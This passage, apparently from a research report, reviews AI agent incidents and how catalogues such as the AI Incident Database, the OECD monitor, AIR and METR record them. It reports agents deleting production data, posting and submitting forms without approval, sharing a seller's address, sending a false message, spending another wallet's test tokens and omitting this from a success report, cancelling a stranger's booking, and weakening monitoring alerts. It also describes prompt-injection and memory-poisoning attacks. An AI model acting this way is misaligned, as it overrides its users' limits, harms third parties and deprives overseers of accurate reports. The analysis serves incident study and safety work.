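The same call was also dangerous when people used it. On April 13, 2026, a Railway customer used it to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the wrong one, according to the customer's post on Railway's forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. A Railway employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap before they closed it. Because a person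 made the same mistake, the PocketOS case doesn't show that agents make it more often than people do.

By May 1, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the programming interface. This helps whoever makes the mistake, but customers still go offline until someone restores the deleted database.

Railway also has its own agent, and Abdelwahab writes that the agent's destructive operations wait for the user's review. But a customer, johanstivenrengifo, says in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that he asked the agent to analyse a connection error and it deleted the database along with its disk. He may have approved the change without reading it, or the review step may have failed, but his short post doesn't include enough detail to tell.

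An earlier case involved Replit's agent, which builds and runs software for users. In July 2025, the agent reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and production data was gone afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists the startup community SaaStr and Jason Lemkin among those harmed.

In both cases, the agent had instructions that should have ruled out the deletion, but nothing enforced them. The database lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer of its agent, so one company could have enforced the freeze with a technical block. At PocketOS, one company made the agent, another made the model and a third ran the storage, and each could reasonably expect one of the others to stop a bad deletion.

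### Muse and the "Always" setting

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put Meta's personal agent Muse in charge of his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Muse, which asks permission before sensitive actions, had then been public for less than three weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted a buyer's offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing about the sale.

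Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* reports, based on Robb's screenshots, that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, left without the keyboard and posted a negative review. Muse then apologised through Robb's account and tried to arrange another pickup. Robb told it not to agree to more pickups without his explicit confirmation.

When Robb first gave Muse access to Marketplace, he chose to "always allow" its actions there, though he could have kept a human check. His pickup address was already in his profile. He says he still expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

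According to Mint, Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, and the company promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Meta also acknowledged an error with another of Robb's items, for which Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum.

Meta's reply probably describes the software correctly, but Robb's complaint is still reasonable, because an agent can stay within a permission that its user misunderstood. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) now explains that purchases need approval every time, while users can allow other tasks without being asked again. Robb was selling, so a rule about purchases might not have covered the offer he never saw. The "Yep, I'm here!" message was false, so no permission setting could have justified it.

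Mint reports the price as $600 and Daily Pakistan as $10. The lower figure is much more plausible, since Robb called the price a lowball and the item was a small Logitech keyboard. Both outlets report that the offer was accepted and the address shared, which matter more for safety. The sale fell through, and Robb and the buyer made amends, but the buyer still knows where Robb lives.

### Posts and forms that nobody approved

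In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. Another engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without that engineer's permission, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Futurism reports that Meta rated this a "SEV1", its second-highest severity level.

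Meta attributes the exposure to human error. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the agent did nothing except answer a question. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the problem by making other checks.

Meta is right that a person took the last step, but the agent also acted when it posted on the forum, and the engineer using it had no chance to refuse the post. If the answer had gone to that engineer first, someone might have noticed the mistake before a colleague relied on it. Meta could withdraw the access once it found the problem, but it couldn't take back anything people had already read.

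News reports of such cases are often retellings, and details change from one to the next. Both articles also mention Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, who tried an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw. Futurism reports that the agent nearly wiped out her inbox, while NDTV reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database lists the event as an attempted deletion.

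In another case involving OpenClaw, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. After the project closed the proposal, the agent allegedly published a blog post with personal accusations against Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's maintainers.

The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown, so it isn't clear whether anyone could have rejected the post before it went up. The person running the agent might have ordered it, approved it or found out about it later. If that person wanted the attack, an approval prompt would not have prevented it, and the case is an example of a harmful user rather than an agent acting on its own. People had read the post before it could be taken down.

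A false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police is much better documented. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes a test in which Anthropic had the model invent sample tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model submitted the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect.

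The model submitted an invented witness statement to a real police department through an online form. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but no rule covered submitting an ordinary form. Safeguards that allow any action not explicitly forbidden have this weakness. Using an offline copy of the website would have kept the statement from reaching the police.

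The police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic found the tip in late September while reviewing its records, told the police on October 8 and published a report the next day. The police also disclosed the incident, which confirmed that it happened.

But a copy of a site protects the real one only if the two are kept separate. In another test from the same report, a research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real government website and submitted the form there.

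### Pictures that left the chat

The evidence on generated images is thinner. The Grok case of early 2026 concerns sexualised images of real people. One account of it, the Korea Times opinion article *Cute faces like Muse Charm are a Trojan horse* (2026), is by a lawyer whose firm is suing xAI, Grok's developer. The suit alleges that Grok enabled the creation of such images of a real person without their consent.

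The allegation doesn't establish what the user typed, whether Grok refused any version of the request, or who published the result. If a user asked for the images, the missing check was a refusal by the model or a filter on the finished picture, and asking that user for approval would not have helped. Regulators or courts could determine these facts from Grok's logs, and their findings would be much stronger evidence than a claim by one side.

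In another case, agents apparently released pictures without being asked. According to Daily Pakistan, an internal OpenAI investigation found about two dozen cases of undesirable agent behaviour, including the exposure of 53 images linked to ChatGPT users. The AI Incident Database describes agents posting user images to outside hosts in 53 instances. OpenAI has not confirmed whether the images showed real people. There was no checkpoint at the call that sent each file out. Any harm came from who could see the pictures, so it hardly matters whether they would have passed a content filter.

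A user's approval also doesn't protect the person in the picture. On July 7, 2026, Meta launched a Muse feature that let people generate images by tagging any public Instagram account. The account's owner could opt out but might not learn that someone had used their photos. Meta withdrew the feature within days, after a backlash over privacy and consent. The user could review and reject every picture, but the account's owner, whose consent mattered, had no part in that check.

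### No solid case of an unapproved phone call

There is no well-documented case of an agent phoning someone on its own initiative and without approval. The closest is a claim, reported in NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, by Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company. He said his assistant, Henry, phoned him unprompted one morning using the telephone service Twilio and a ChatGPT voice interface.

The evidence for the story is Finn's word and a video of the agent talking to him. Commenters debated whether the agent was just automation that he had allowed to call him. A log of the agent's tool calls and Finn's earlier instructions could show whether he had set up the call himself. Even if the story is true, the agent called its owner and not a stranger.

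ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes an AI voice called Daniel that phoned a radio host in Brisbane to talk about property. She took several minutes to realise that Daniel wasn't a person. She hadn't agreed to the call, but Daniel was a sales system, which a business sets up to call people. This is a different problem from an agent that makes calls without its user's approval.

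TechRadar's *Meta Muse leste en forfatters private meldinger uten tillatelse*, an article in Norwegian, reports that a security researcher found that someone could manipulate Muse into sending voice recordings to an attacker's server. The demonstration of this weakness involved no real victim.

The lack of cases may partly reflect how new the feature is. AI Rudder (2026), a company that sells AI phone calls, says that Muse and xAI's Grok Bot were still piloting them in November 2026. Its own product, CALL-E, asks the user to approve the exact plan for each call, because "a call can't be unsent". That is a sensible reason to check before dialling, but the press release gives no figures on how well the check works. TechRadar reports that Meta was considering human operators for some sensitive calls.

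Spoken failures may also leave less evidence than written ones. A deleted database is easy to notice and a blog post stays online, but unless someone recorded a phone call, the person who answered may have nothing to show a journalist.

### Money the model judged to be worthless

On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, while in training, spent funds from a wallet that nobody had given it. Its task was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy contracts, a kind of program, on Sepolia. Sepolia is a network for testing Ethereum cryptocurrency software, and deploying a contract there costs a fee in tokens that have no value outside testing.

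OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from one it found, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model was free to work out how to complete the task, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

The steps are unusually clear because OpenAI published parts of the model's reasoning:

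1. The model tried to get free test tokens from the services that hand them out, and failed.
2. It wrote a script that derived accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use and that anyone can look up. A recovery phrase gives control of a wallet.
3. It checked the balances of 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens.
4. It asked itself whether using the funds was ethical, then reasoned that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia tokens were "valueless".
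5. It paid the fee, deployed the contracts and reported success without mentioning where the money came from.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the reasoning in the fourth step. OpenAI concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting permission from the wallet's owner. That estimate may have been right, because anyone can use a wallet whose recovery phrase is public, and losing test tokens does its owner little harm. But the same reasoning would be dangerous with a real wallet, where the model could misjudge what the money is worth to its owner.

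Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, which goes further than OpenAI's statement that it "did not disclose" it. Leaving something out of a summary doesn't prove an intent to deceive. If the model considered the money worthless, it might have left out the source as unimportant. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the summary would not learn what the agent did.

OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, three months after it happened. It occurred during a training run, which the company's monitor for internal coding agents may not have covered. OpenAI has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access during such runs. Engadget reports that the company now also monitors all the traffic and alerts its security staff if a model gets past the safeguards.

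Only OpenAI has the full log, so outsiders have to trust its selection of quotes. By contrast, OpenAI had two outside organisations assess the models' behaviour in the much larger breach of Hugging Face, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

In a similar case in Melbourne, a man named Andrew used an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top, explaining that it was testing whether the booking software checked who was allowed to cancel. The software didn't, and Andrew moved up to third.

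He asked the agent to undo this, and it replied, "Bad news — I can't add them back", according to Business Today's *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack*. The other customer lost a place in the queue, a small but real harm.

Reports differ in emphasis about what Andrew wanted. Business Today stresses that he never asked for the removal. The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* adds that the agent had already used a software flaw to book him into classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and that he asked about the waiting list after it told him this. He may therefore have expected it to try something irregular. That doesn't make him responsible for a cancellation he hadn't heard about, but his request, "can you move me up?", was ambiguous given that the agent had just found a security flaw.

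### The missing checkpoint in each case

In the table, a checkpoint means any point at which a person or a technical limit could have stopped the harm.

| Case | Missing checkpoint | Could anyone undo the result? | Main source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token limited to the test environment, or a delay before deletion | Yes, Railway recovered the data | The founder and Railway |
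| Replit | A technical block during the code freeze | Unclear | Incident catalogue |
| Muse | Confirmation before accepting an offer and sharing an address | The sale, but not the disclosure | The user, partly confirmed by Meta |
| Meta's workplace agent | Approval before posting, then a check of the advice | The access, but not what people had read | Press reports and Meta |
| Matplotlib | Approval before publication, unless the operator wanted the post | Only in part | Incident catalogue |
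| Philadelphia tip | A sealed test site, or approval before submitting a form | A spam filter stopped it | Anthropic and the police |
| Grok images | Probably a refusal or an output filter | Unclear | A lawyer for the claimant |
| ChatGPT users' images | A check on calls that send files out | Unclear | OpenAI's investigation, through press reports |
| Test-network wallet | A block on live internet access, or approval before spending | The spent tokens had no market value | OpenAI |
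| Gym waiting list | A check of who may cancel a booking, or approval before cancelling | Not by the agent | The user, through press reports |

The table can make the remedy look easier than it is, because a case report shows where a check was missing but can't prove that the check would have worked. If PocketOS's agent had asked for approval before deleting the volume, the prompt would probably have given the volume's ID number and not mentioned customers. The agent was also operating on the assumption that it was cleaning up a test environment. The request would have looked routine, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even a command that was clearly dangerous.

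In several of these cases, a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's attention is safer. The narrower token, the sealed test site and the permission check the gym lacked would all have worked even if the agent was confident and the user was busy. They would not have helped Robb, because the agent had to write to buyers to do its job. A pickup eventually requires an address, so someone still had to decide which buyer should get it.

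## What incident catalogues can and cannot count

An incident catalogue collects many case reports, but its size does not measure how often agents fail. None of the main catalogues records the tool calls that ended without harm, and their totals depend on where the editors look, what they accept and what they count as one event.

### How the AI Incident Database accepts an event

People submit published sources to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new event or one already recorded. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets three main conditions for a new incident. The source must describe a specific event, somebody must have suffered harm or come close to it, and the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A second article or a later lawsuit about the same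 event becomes another report under the same incident number.

The AI Incident Database records allegations without determining whether they are true. For example, one incident from September 2026 is based on a Reddit user's report that a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 live project files in 103 seconds. According to the database's *AI agent system users*, nobody has independently verified the report.

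The rule on near harm limits what incident catalogues can show about whether checks work. Editors can record a near harm when a bank employee stops a transfer that a scammer with a cloned voice has talked a customer into, but usually not when the system's own safeguard stops the event. A tool call that a rule-based gate blocks would therefore normally leave no record. The same probably applies when a user rejects a call in an approval prompt, because Atherton and McGregor count human operators as part of an AI system. The AI Incident Database files an unexploited weakness as an "issue" (an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected) rather than an incident.

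Counts of agent incidents also depend on tags, which editors add and revise. The page for the tag "AI agent system users" describes five incidents, but its list of related entities includes at least six more involving agents, among them the gym waiting list and Muse's sale of the keyboard. Atherton and McGregor warn that such counts reflect current tagging and may change after a clean-up. Labels that separate actual harm from possible harm are optional, and in 2024 only 214 of more than 750 incidents had them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

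### How the OECD's monitor labels the news

The OECD's monitor uses only news, and language models do most of the sorting. A news service groups articles into events. One model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and if the labels differ, the event takes the most common one. An event with one article about actual damage and two about possible damage would be labelled a hazard. The OECD doesn't verify the articles. Its description of the method gives the number of incidents and hazards per day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

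The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted more than once.

This may have happened with the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* labels the event an incident because "the harm has materialized". The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* labels it a hazard because there is "no indication of realized harm". Yet the second entry's summary reports unauthorised access and breaches at the same two companies, and both entries list economic or property harm and reputational harm.

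A language model wrote both explanations. The second entry covers OpenAI's wider investigation into several escapes, so the articles behind it may have contained less about the victims. That could explain why the labels differ, but not why the second entry contradicts itself. Under the OECD's definitions, a break-in that harmed a company's property is an incident, so the first label fits better. This breach appears once in a count of incidents and twice if hazards are included.

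Some entries don't describe a specific failure. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps as Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Outpaces* (2026) covers a security company's warning about breaches that agents could cause in future. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of media coverage, so a theme's share can fall even while its number of events rises.

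### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Neither catalogue was built to record agent incidents, so Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) created one, AIR, which they describe in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, research papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, which cover disclosures from 2022 to September 5, 2026. Each record needs a source that the researchers retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

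One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked them all. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer, Anaconda, sells security products for agents. Such a company benefits if agents look dangerous. The researchers planned a correction process independent of Anaconda, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

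Unlike the AI Incident Database, AIR accepts demonstrations of weaknesses, but it labels realized harm separately. The table shows how many events became public in each way, first for the whole registry and then for the records in which a generative system itself acted.

| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Generative system acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
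| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

In the last two columns, 81 of 336 records (24%) involve realized harm. This share doesn't measure the chance that a failing agent hurts someone, because 242 of the records are disclosures and demonstrations, and people who look for weaknesses usually take care not to harm anyone. Another 242 harmless findings would have lowered the share to 14% without making agents any less dangerous.

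The 24% is also less certain than it looks, because many records come from the same few websites. A standard calculation, which treats every record as independent, gives an interval of 20–29%. When Kumar and colleagues redrew their sample 10,000 times, picking whole websites at random instead of single records, the interval widened to 15–38%. One security research site, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Even the wider interval applies only to this collection, not to agents in general.

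### Why 8% and 54% don't show that approval works

Among the same 336 records, 8% of those about approval-gated systems involve realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. (An approval-gated system asks a person to confirm a consequential action.) It would be easy to conclude that approval prevents most harm. The counts behind the percentages don't support this:

| How the event became public | Approval-gated: harm / records | Fully autonomous: harm / records |
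|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 1 / 1 | 17 / 17 |
| A failure with no adversary | 1 / 1 | 13 / 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 0 / 13 | 1 / 20 |
| A research demonstration | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 |
| Total | 2 / 25 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, make up 23 of the 25 approval-gated records but 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Harm occurred in none of the 23 approval-gated disclosures and demonstrations and in 2 of the 26 fully autonomous ones. Among attacks and failures in actual use, harm occurred in both of the approval-gated records and in 30 of the 33 fully autonomous ones. The two kinds of system therefore look much alike when events of the same type are compared.

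If the approval-gated records had the same mix of events as the fully autonomous ones, and the harm share for each event type stayed the same, 33 of 59 (56%) would involve harm, slightly more than for the autonomous systems. This calculation depends on just two harmful records, so it doesn't show that approval is useless. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment using the mix of events in the whole registry, which gave 41% for approval-gated systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They warn that the counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

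More records of the same kind wouldn't show how much harm an approval step prevents. In an invented example, agents with an approval step propose 1,000 harmful calls and people refuse 900 of them. The refused calls harm nobody and seldom make the news, so a catalogue might list only the other 100, all of which caused harm. If agents without an approval step make the same 1,000 calls, all of them cause harm. The share of records with harm is 100% in both cases, even though approval stopped 90% of the harmful calls in the first. Measuring the benefit requires either the refused calls, which a company's logs may contain, or an experiment like Anthropic's with the paid testers.

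In AIR, Kumar and colleagues labelled autonomy by how independently the agent acted during the event, not by what the product allows. Because Robb had chosen "always allow", Muse's keyboard sale would presumably not count as approval-gated. A case in which an agent got around its confirmation step might not count either. AIR's approval-gated group could therefore leave out some of the cases in which approval failed.

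### Failures without an attacker

In 92 of AIR's records, a system failed without an adversary triggering the failure, and 87 of these failures caused actual harm. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had ordered. Judging by the counts, 44 of the 92 involve physical machines, such as vehicles, that don't use generative AI. Among generative systems that took actions, 34 of the 81 records of actual harm, or 42%, involved no adversary.

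All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, by contrast, begin with an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. A developer who tested an agent only on InjecAgent would not test for the kind of failure in those 34 records. Kumar and colleagues also matched InjecAgent's tools to the 12 settings and components in AIR's classification, assigning 434 cases to office assistants, 434 to browser agents, 186 to coding agents and none to the other nine. To cover failures that involve no attacker, they suggest changing the agent's workload, permissions or starting conditions without adding malicious text.

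Catalogues may undercount attacks relative to accidents, because a successful injection is harder to notice than a deleted database. The 42% is therefore not an estimate of the share of real-world harm that happens without attackers.

### METR's scores for overreach and deception

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, selects its cases by what the agent appeared to be trying to do. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each one for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user.

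Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the case within its tier. Seven of the 44 cases come from that model's system card (the safety report its developer published), so a second grader from another company would be useful.

The word "knowingly" excludes many accidents. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens had considered whether this was ethical, so its case would presumably receive a score for overreach. PocketOS's agent apparently guessed that it was deleting only test data, so its case might not qualify for METR's list, although the agent did far more damage.

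Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld far more severe incidents.

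METR's list can't be used to rank companies by safety, because a company that publishes nothing about its agents' failures would look safest. METR took 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose those it considered most interesting.

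### Nearly 700 cases from posts on X

News reports and company documents miss many failures that users mention only on social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for these on X. The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction openly. They collected posts with a screenshot or a link to a chat from October 2025 to March 2026, and narrowed them down in stages:

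| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a fast language model passed as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging | 698 |

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* reports over 18,000 transcripts, about a tenth of the study's 183,420. Dividing the number of incidents by either figure doesn't give a failure rate, because the first model had already picked out suspicious posts.

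Of the 698 incidents, 516 got the minimum score of 5, which means the evidence pointed to misalignment or concealment but was partial, concerned something minor or was of doubtful credibility. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer in a blog post. The agent's owner later published its standing instructions, which, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, weren't explicitly designed to cause such an attack.

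The scores seem reasonable. On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the reviewers and Claude saw the same posts, so their agreement doesn't show that the posts are accurate. A screenshot can be fake, or it can omit an earlier message in which the user asked for the behaviour.

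Merging posts about the same incident was harder. The story of an agent deleting emails from Summer Yue's inbox accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, and the researchers correctly counted it as one incident. But they counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, even though they described two as later reports of events already in the group and one as a round-up of several agents' failures. One of the five is almost certainly about the code-freeze deletion of July 2025, three months before the search period began, so a post can appear months after the failure it describes.

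Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the topic doesn't fully explain the rise. But the use of agents also grew quickly during those months, and OpenClaw came out in November 2025. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, incidents could rise fivefold even if the failure rate per task stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible explanation, along with more capable models and changes in what people report.

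It is also unclear how many of the cases involved scheming. The researchers told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they concede that the more severe harms may also be errors. In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. The agent may have run the command on the wrong folder. The user lost the files either way, but a developer would need a different fix for a wrong path than for an agent pursuing its own goal.

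### Why the totals can't be added together

A single entry can stand for very different amounts of harm:

- The AI Incident Database has one incident for credentials that Claude Code saved and that later appeared in public code. Researchers found 5,343 that still worked.
- AIR gives a malware campaign one record, however many victims it has.
- The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry for the entire study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, with its nearly 700 cases.

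Catalogues also draw on one another. AIR's researchers searched other incident databases, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to relabel reports from the AI Incident Database. A trend that appears in both MIT's tracker and the original database is therefore only one piece of evidence. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that many failures never reach catalogues that rely heavily on news.

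It is hard to estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between catalogues, as biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by checking how many they catch twice. A famous incident is likely to appear in every catalogue and an obscure one in none. Kumar and colleagues likewise say that the duplicates among their own sources can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

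### Missing information about speech and media tools

AIR excludes deepfakes, and none of its 12 categories for the system component involved is specific to speech or generated media. Tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources also lack information about what happened to any safeguards, so at most 97 could help show whether a check existed and worked.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover cloned voices and synthetic media, but according to Kumar and colleagues, neither consistently requires details such as how independently an agent acted or which tools it could use. A harmful picture that an agent made and posted by itself could therefore be listed alongside fakes that people deliberately ordered, with no standard field to tell them apart.

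None of these catalogues can give a reliable count of the pictures or recordings that agents have released without approval. They also have no standard field for identifying unapproved phone calls, so the lack of a well-documented case is weak evidence that such calls are rare.

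## What an incident report must contain and how incidents are judged

Incident catalogues have many blanks because they depend on public accounts, which rarely include an agent's logs. The companies that build and run agents could fill in these blanks. Researchers have proposed two lists of what the companies' incident reports should contain, one for incidents in general and one for attacks.

### Three kinds of cause

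Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from aviation, where investigators look past a pilot's mistake to the working conditions, supervision and company practices behind it. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident in a similar way:

- **System factors** stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
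- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with an injected instruction.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible faults in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label and don't assume that agents think like people. They illustrate the four errors with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code and duplicate it, fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out the code that handles errors.

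The cognitive error comes last in the chain, and the other factors help explain it. For example, if an injected instruction on a web page makes an agent send a user's data to a stranger, the developer could improve the scaffold's filter, and the company using the agent could block the page. If the report records only that the agent leaked data, they won't have the information they need for either fix.

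### Which records test which cause

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of cause to the records that could confirm it or rule it out:

| Record | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs | System factors |
| User's prompts, material the agent read, details of the tools | Contextual factors |
| The model's reasoning, replies and actions, with times and identifiers | All three |
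| Exact settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by running the incident again |

An investigator who has only the documentation and the tool details can't tell what kind of error the agent made. The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. As a further check, the investigator can rerun the incident with one change, such as different wording in a tool's result, and see whether the agent still fails.

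Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep in case investigators ask:

| | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and scaffold |
| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Training details, test results and change logs |
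| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and login requirements | Attempted calls, results, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

For severe incidents, they would also give investigators secure access to the model and the scaffold's code.

The second column is useful only if the logs still exist. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. Under agreements with some approved customers, it normally stored nothing. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent test tokens from a stranger's wallet, and a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

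The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Public advisories describe the attack, but not whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders can't judge how well the fix works without knowing which of these happened.

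### What attacks add to the record

An attacker may have prepared an incident long before the harmful call. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) combined the views of 23 experts from universities and industry to decide what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list overlaps with the one by Ezell and colleagues, but they ask for more detail in four areas.

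An incident report must include a record of what the agent wrote to memory and later read back. Suppose an agent reads a poisoned document on Monday and saves a note that a supplier has a new bank account. On Friday, the user asks it to pay that supplier, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. Friday's log shows a payment the user requested, and only the memory record shows that the account details came from Monday's note.

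Agents may delegate tasks through a chain of other agents before one calls a tool, so the report should identify the person or agent that started the task and, for each call, whose identity and permissions the calling agent used. Without this, an investigator can't distinguish a malicious user from a compromised agent further down the chain.

The report should also list the tools the agent used, with their arguments and responses, and the tools it could have used but didn't. Pustozerova and colleagues compare an agent's tool access to the permissions of phone apps, which often request more than they need. A long list of unused tools shows how much worse the incident could have been and which permissions the company could remove.

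An incident report needs to record both the autonomy an agent's design permits and the autonomy it had during the incident. Muse could ask Matt Robb before acting on Marketplace, but he had chosen "always allow". A report that recorded only what the design permits would not show that nobody was checking the sale.

Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store the records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, because a compromised agent might edit its own logs. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

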